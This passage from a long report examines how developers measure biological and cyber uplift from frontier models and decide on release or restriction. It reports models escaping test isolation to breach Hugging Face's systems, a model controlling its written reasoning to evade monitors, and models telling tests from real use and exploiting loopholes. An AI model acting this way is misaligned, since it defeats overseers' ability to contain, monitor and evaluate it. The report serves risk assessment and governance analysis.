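Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have tried to bring all these harms into one process. Barrett and colleagues use the same set of checks to cover effects on fundamental rights and help with weapons before a decision to proceed. Raman and colleagues include severe harm to both public safety and human rights in their definition of intolerable risk. An earlier draft of their recommendations covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities, but they widened it after consulting outside experts. They now warn that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse could draw attention away from harms that are already happening.

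B would stay in the assessment under either document. But Raman and colleagues also recommend mapping likelihood against severity to identify intolerable risks, while under the UN guide severity should dominate. The two approaches could therefore rank different harms first, even when working from the same list.

Dividing the work among the three groups might achieve more. Human rights assessors would decide which harms need attention and in what order, and make sure someone talks to the patients. Security specialists would write scenarios about a biology graduate with a rented laboratory, the gang with its stolen files, and a thief who copies the weights. Engineers would then test the safeguards against those scenarios and use the results to argue how much risk remains.

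Working together would also help them notice when a precaution against one risk makes the other worse. To reduce A, the developer might check users' identities and store their conversations about biology. If thieves stole that archive, they could use it to extort another group of people. The developer could check identities without keeping the conversations, but slow misuse would then be harder to detect.

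Suppose the combined safeguards cut the probability of A to 1 in 100,000 a year, or ten expected deaths, and cut the number of patients extorted from 20,000 to 2,000. The next precaution against A would cost £500 million a year and prevent five more expected deaths, a benefit worth £5 million at HSE's benchmark. An engineer could fairly call that cost grossly disproportionate and accept the remaining risk of A. A security specialist would accept that risk only until someone found a way around the filter.

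A human rights assessor would point out that the developer knows the 2,000 patients will suffer if it releases the model, and that it remains responsible to them however much would be lost by preventing this. Ziosi and colleagues list it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If it should, B alone could block the release and, with it, drugs that would save 500 lives a year. If it should not, someone has to decide how many extorted patients are acceptable in exchange for those drugs. An engineer could calculate an answer by putting a price on each patient's suffering, but under human rights standards that calculation would not settle what the developer owes them.

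## How do developers measure whether a model really helps an attacker?

Testers can't measure uplift directly by giving the model to would-be attackers and counting the attacks, so they use substitutes. These range from quick tests that are little like a real attack to realistic ones that are slow and expensive.

| Evidence | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
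| Knowledge tests | Ask the model hard questions and mark its answers | Whether the model has expert knowledge | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a goal | Whether it can do the work alone | Whether it would succeed outside the test |
| Expert probing | Have specialists question the model at length | Which parts of a plan it gets right and where it fails | How a novice would manage |
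| Human trials | Compare people with and without the model | Uplift on one task | Uplift on other tasks, or from newer models |
| Real misuse | Study attackers' activity after release | What attackers actually try | What they hide, and what they would have done without the model |

Developers often combine several of these. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a human trial, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and knowledge tests.

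### What a virology exam measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on biology testing, the model reads about a laboratory problem and has to work out which factors matter and which to change.

To get a question right, the model has to pick out all the true statements from a list of 4 to 10. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. Their baseline score is only 21.6%.

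Strict marking exaggerates differences in knowledge. Suppose a question has seven statements and errors on them are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right 21% of the time, while someone who judges each correctly 93% of the time gets it right 60% of the time. The second score is almost three times the first, though the two people disagree on relatively few statements.

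OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR (2026). A high score doesn't establish that a model can coach a novice, although a low score would once have been good evidence that it could not. After a model has outscored most experts, an assessor learns little from a few more points.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

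SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

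The variants shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Some had all the protections that ordinary users would encounter. Another lacked the biological classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but kept the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI did not release, had neither. Comparing the variants helps testers tell whether a model fails to help because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards prevent it.

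The first variant without classifiers scored about 61% on the VCT, and about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. That was roughly three percentage points above the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

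These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, which can change the results considerably. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio noted that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its tests. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 24 of the rest correctly. It scores 24% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if testers ignore them. Neither number reliably measures the model's ability, since it might have done unusually well or badly on the questions it refused.

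SecureBio also tested the model as an agent. One task was to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, sometimes beating the published results. Another task tested whether the model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

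The most important finding was that, on the same task with the classifiers off, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping with the method, which a user could then have applied to the dangerous material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request from the start.

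Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed the problem. The problem still mattered because attackers may find a way past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. The correction is harder to judge because the updated variant's perfect result came from the task that OpenAI already knew had exposed the weakness. That result is weaker evidence about how the variant would handle other kinds of dangerous requests.

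Specialists at SecureBio also question models directly, which can reveal errors and abilities that a scored test would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concluded that an earlier OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, although the model still needed human input. Experts who tested Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic found substantially more risk in some steps toward a biological weapon, but The Stack reported that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

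An expert can say exactly where a plan would fail, but has a harder time judging whether a novice would notice the failure or would have thought to ask the question.

### Trials with people

A human uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers give two groups the same task and the same resources, except that the comparison group doesn't get the model.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to test whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a full plan. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need to complete.

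Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, "received much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, as quoted in AI for Less Suffering. This was much better evidence of uplift than a knowledge test. But the groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could change the result, and writing a good plan doesn't prove that someone could carry it out.

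Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, ran a longer trial of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

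Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of the novices with model access said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

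*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of this question. Active Site, the researchers' organisation, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers.

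Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no written procedures or human guidance. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group.

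Other results were more favourable to the models. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the model group got through. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a model makes success somewhat less likely) to 2.62.

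The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is decent evidence that models in mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

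### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

An exam question is written by an expert who has already selected the relevant facts, so it does not test whether a novice in a laboratory can notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a model might have spotted problems that way.

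OpenAI has acknowledged part of this gap. In November 2026, its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks on raw laboratory data and noted that real laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. Existing tests often use clean charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This was another cause of the trial's result, from which many people had drawn the stronger conclusion that hands-on skill is a barrier no chatbot can remove.

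In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, choose a method and then assemble the pieces. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the work by hand was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed, however, that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a workable plan, and as many as 41% of them finished the task.

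If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab. It also covers only one task in the sequence.

The distinction matters for predicting risk because better models make fewer mistakes but would not fix a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

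*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. Researchers watched how they used the AI and the equipment and how they worked with each other, which would help explain a disappointing result.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used newer models, but for AI research. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured only the difference between the two models. A biology trial with this design would help developers judge whether a new release adds danger, but it could miss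 how much the older model had already added.

### The UK's cyber tests

Testers can imitate a real attack more closely in cybersecurity, because an AI agent can do nearly all the work on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and asks models to break in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulated attacks, against a weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

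AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and where AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI told the models to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems and gave them no further instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

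The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability, not what a public user would get. Automated software protected the computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. An alert security team would have plenty of time to notice something in 15 hours. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

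AISI had also disabled some Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. But some differences may have made the test harder, because the network had no real users and none of the neglected old equipment that often gives hackers a way in. The model might also have done better with more computing time, better software around it or a human guide.

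Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that the model can attack this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts, and it would still be a very capable attacker. The results are much weaker evidence about how the model would do against a company with a working security team.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission hardly matters for complete novices, who could not have broken in on their own and now only have to type a goal, because they gain nearly everything the agent can do. Professional hackers might have succeeded anyway, so the agent could mostly save them time and money, and only a trial with skilled people could measure that gain.

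### Tests that are too short, too easy or too hard

A model's test result is a lower limit on what it can do, because a tester may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took at least 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every attempt after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures, and the model would have looked less dangerous.

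Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

A saturated test, one that models have almost completely solved, leaves little room for a better model to score higher. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports from its own tests that the model solved 20 of 22 short cyber challenges at least once. But it solved none of the hardest challenges on real software and hardware, and neither had GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that is too easy or too hard can hide a large difference between two models.

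The challenges in between were more informative. On those that Irregular rated hard, success rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely. AISI's result alone might suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was harmless, while Irregular's alone might lead a reader to underestimate how quickly a whole attack can become possible when each step becomes a little more reliable.

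### Evidence from real attackers

No test can establish what attackers will choose to do. The only direct evidence that misuse is happening comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who described how the group uses AI, and from AI companies' own security analyses. Those analyses, cited by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that criminals and groups associated with states use AI to help with cyberattacks.

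Evidence from real-world misuse has gaps. Companies cannot see what people do with downloaded models, and a careful attacker will disguise the purpose of each request. Even when investigators find an attacker's conversations, they do not know whether the attack would have failed without the model. The evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release that model.

An absence of known cases is more reassuring for attacks that many people attempt. If thousands of criminals used a model for months and none managed a particular kind of fraud with it, that would be reassuring. Very few people attempt biological attacks, so several years without a known case would be unsurprising even if a model had made such an attack much easier.

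### Why developers "could not rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this decision "precautionary and provisional".

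OpenAI reached a similar position on cyberattacks in August 2026. Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest category of cyber danger, and the company increased its testing of safeguards. A model can reach that category by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tested something close to this, but on a simulated, undefended target.

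Findings like these have become common because the inexpensive tests are mainly useful for ruling out danger. A developer could once do that when a model failed an exam, but current models pass, and passing does not prove that they are dangerous. Human trials could reduce this uncertainty, but SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report, while Active Site's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after that, by which time developers had newer models.

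Even if there were time to run a trial, it might not settle the question, because capability thresholds are so loosely worded. Two assessors could accept Active Site's estimate of 1.4 and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Adding safeguards under this much doubt is sensible. But "could not rule it out" can describe both a model that barely passed one exam and a model that broke into every network its testers built. The phrase would be more useful if developers stated before testing which results would rule the danger out and which would confirm it.

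### Why a score is not a probability of harm

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% on the VCT is the share of questions it got right among those it answered. It is not the chance that a novice using the model could make a virus, since the VCT tests troubleshooting, which is only one part of an attack.

Rates of safeguard failure are also easy to misread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's tests, reports a 2.9% chance per attempt of tricking GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with biological weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

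Real attempts are not independent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. People averaged about 1,260 attempts each, enough for practically everyone to succeed at least once if skill made no difference. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Some of the others may have given up quickly, but the failure rate evidently depends a great deal on who is trying.

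To estimate the risk of an attack, developers have to combine the measured uplift with an attacker's chance of success without a model and the number of people who will try, which no test of a model can measure. In the invented four-step biological attack, a lone novice had a 0.02% chance of success without a model, and a model could help only with the laboratory work. Active Site estimated that, pooled across its three core tasks, a model made completion 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the novice's chance by that estimate gives about 0.026%, with a range of 0.014% to 0.047%.

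## How does an assessment become a decision to release, restrict or withhold?

Deciding whether to release a model requires both a risk estimate and a judgment about how much risk is too much. OpenAI published its reasoning about GPT-6 Astra at several stages in August and September 2026. Astra was the first model to reach the highest risk level in the company's safety framework.

### What OpenAI's rules required

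OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two capability thresholds. A model rated "High" would make an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, because an insider could misuse it, or it could act on its own, before release.

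A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack, or by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

Under the framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI had not specified them when it published this version in April 2025, and it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

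Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and it is the only party with formal power over the decision that is independent of the executives who make it.

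The staff who support this process may have changed shortly before the Astra decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The pause covered part of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

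Astra's own test results then raised a separate concern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

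On 18 August, many of these activities were still on hold, along with OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

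Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

The pause was still only partial, while the framework called for a halt. OpenAI could reply that the halt applied only to models that had reached Critical, and that on 7 August it had not established that the model had done so, only that it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and confirmed the Critical rating four days later.

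OpenAI described the measures it had taken but did not publish a general standard for Critical models, which weakens that defence. Outsiders cannot tell whether work resumed because the safeguards met a standard or because the company was satisfied with what it had built.

### Why OpenAI released a "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Much of the evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack a widely used browser and operating system but were not allowed to give it ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model needed 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

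OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because two targets fall short of "many" and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. It chose the more cautious rating, and AISI's later tests suggest that choice was sound.

But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The rating determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, and its judgement that those safeguards were sufficient determined the release. The framework allows three main arguments for such a judgement about misuse:

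- Users cannot get the dangerous help.
- Monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm.
- The people who have access can be trusted not to cause severe harm.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to detect abuse, and made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could ask for defensive help, such as reviewing code for flaws, but could not use Astra to write attacks.

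In OpenAI's tests of known tricks for getting harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI designed this fixed set of tricks to defeat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. The tests also cover only the model's own refusals. In public use, classifiers could block some of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse. The share they would block matters more to the release decision than the refusal rate alone.

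OpenAI concluded that the safeguards met its standard of "sufficiently minimiz[ing]" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company has to be, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

One of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning and stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also notes that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. That is more reassuring about a model acting on its own than about misuse, because an attacker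 who got past the model's refusals could give it the same instruction as the testers.

### Has the revised framework appeared?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It therefore released its first Critical model under the existing framework, which it had expected to update before the release.

OpenAI has since proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said on 18 November that it now monitored all internal uses of its models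 that involve tools. These publications describe better practice, but outsiders still can't tell from them when a Critical model has to stay in development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. The two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, so it is unclear whether breaking the halt rule would also violate California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks.

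### How Anthropic has restricted its models

Anthropic has used several kinds of restriction. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 to the public with added protections. These included defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's refusals on many different requests (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

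In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to the whole Claude Mythos Preview model. This was a stronger precaution than relying on refusals and filters, which people with access might work around. But it also kept the public from using the model for purposes unrelated to hacking.

In November 2026, Anthropic offered the same underlying model as two products with different restrictions. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

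OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. It released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted, then in November introduced a separate model for finding software flaws and developing fixes. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* that only authorised security researchers could use the new model.

Both companies therefore have more options than releasing or withholding a model. Newman and colleagues worry that withholding will disappear as an option in practice. They argue that a plan for a model approaching an intolerable level of risk has to include "saying no". Astra's delay lasted less than four weeks from OpenAI's first warning, so it shows that a company can postpone a model but not that it would permanently give one up.

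### Would another company have decided differently?

The same test results could lead to a different decision at another company. Suppose a model helped expert virologists, but not novices, design a dangerous new pathogen. According to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison from May 2025, the model would have counted as Critical under OpenAI's framework, which would have required a halt, and as at least High under Microsoft's. Google DeepMind and Meta listed no threshold for help to experts, so the finding might not have triggered any action under their policies.

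Google also sets an early-warning threshold below the level that requires full safeguards. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed this threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google sped up its work on safeguards and released the model anyway. OpenAI's early warning about Astra led it to pause some work, partly because its Critical level applies during development as well as release.

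xAI's August 2025 framework took another approach. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. Under that test alone, the company could release a very capable model that refused reliably, but would have to hold back a much weaker one that answered too often.

Developers may have changed these rules since 2025. The example still shows why two companies can truthfully report that they followed their frameworks even though only one would have released the model.

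### What if a competitor goes first?

A company's decision may also depend on what its competitors have released. For example, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a less protected model, but it must announce publicly that it is doing so.

Competitors' releases can also affect the decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers how much danger other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It can do this without meeting that clause's conditions, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases. A careless release by another company could therefore make borderline safeguards look acceptable without any formal change to the rules. OpenAI justified Astra's release by its own safeguards, so competitors do not seem to have been decisive in that case.

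Competition puts even more pressure on promises to stop work altogether. According to METR, companies' safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has the right protections. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

There is a reasonable argument for removing such a promise. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, a developer that took fewer precautions may still release the dangerous model. The careful company would also fall behind in studying the newest systems.

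But every developer can make this argument, including those that overestimate how careful they are. A promise to pause is most useful when keeping it would be expensive, and removing the promise makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its word. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a leading company can afford to slow down alone for a few weeks. It is much less clear whether one could do so for a year, and a joint agreement would probably be more realistic than relying on one company to volunteer.

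### Why downloadable weights change the decision

OpenAI can change Astra's safeguards after release because it runs the model on servers it controls. It would lose that ability if it published the weights.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, identifies five main practices that developers rely on. Two change the model itself, two control how people use it, and the fifth, evaluation before release, helps developers decide on the other safeguards and on the conditions of release. Publishing the weights affects each of them differently:

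| Practice | How it reduces misuse | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns | The gap remains, but a user can train the model on the missing material |
| Training after the main learning phase | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | A user can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | Detects abuse so that the developer can block it | The developer cannot see private use |
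| Access control | Limits who can use the model or its strongest functions | The developer can no longer limit access |
| Evaluation before release | Shows which safeguards the model needs | Testers also have to consider what users could turn the model into |

Filtering training data matters most for a model with downloadable weights, because it is the safeguard that takes the most work to undo. It is probably more useful against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A developer can leave out specialised papers on pathogens and still have a good general-purpose model, but much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

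Even the safeguards for models that stay on a developer's servers are fairly new. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) described these measures as "nascent" and set out their known limits.

The Preparedness Framework treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a new deployment if the earlier reports on its abilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It also suggests that testers train the model further before such a release, since attackers could do the same.

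Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version still did worse than o3, a model available only through OpenAI's servers, which the company had rated below its High capability threshold in both areas. It was slightly better at some biological tasks than other downloadable models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what people could already do with them.

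This was a much better test than asking the ordinary version dangerous questions and counting its refusals. It measured what an attacker could get after removing the safeguards, at least with the methods that OpenAI's researchers had at the time. But people keep finding better ways to use and train models. If someone finds one for Astra, OpenAI can test the model again and tighten its safeguards, whereas for gpt-oss it could only warn people.

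As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that testers have missed a danger that would cause ten expected deaths for every month it continues. If the developer can discover and fix the problem in one month, the expected toll is 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 death. If attackers can use the downloaded model for five years, it is 0.1 × 10 × 60 = 60 deaths. The difference would be smaller if society improved its defences in the meantime, but a developer publishing weights still needs a larger safety margin.

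Publishing weights also lets researchers examine the model directly, and lets a hospital use it without sending patients' records to another company. For a weak model, these benefits may easily justify the risk. For one like Astra, publishing the weights would remove the monitoring and access controls that OpenAI relied on, and a skilled user could train away the refusals that remained. It is hard to see how OpenAI could then reach the same conclusion about the risk.

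### What restriction costs, and who gets access

Restrictions also stop people who mean no harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it eventually intended, and might interrupt long-running tasks or work unrelated to security. Customers who reach the model through their own software cannot review and approve a flagged action, so their task stops. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses.

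Biologists may face similar problems. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 of 60 questions on troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to making a biological threat. A model that will not answer such questions is less useful to terrorists, but also to scientists who have good reasons to ask them.

Tiered access is meant to reduce this problem by giving vetted people functions that others cannot use. It makes most sense when a request reveals little about the user's intentions. Someone who asks for a working attack on a browser might want to prove to its makers that a flaw is serious, or to break into other people's computers. A filter receives the same request in both cases, so the user's identity and employer may be better evidence of intent than the wording.

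OpenAI runs its tiered access for security work through a programme called Daybreak. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI had added two tiers, Blue and Red. Astra's advanced functions went first to a small group of testers, and access through Daybreak Blue was to follow.

OpenAI's main argument for the programme is that defenders have a brief advantage. It argues that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. Defenders who can use the strongest models first can find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits to help pay for this work.

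This argument is strongest for flaws in widely used software. A few experts with access to Astra could find a flaw in a browser, and the browser's makers could then protect billions of people with an update. The argument is weaker for mistakes in how a particular hospital or water company has set up its network. Each organisation has to find its own mistakes, so organisations left out of the programme remain exposed.

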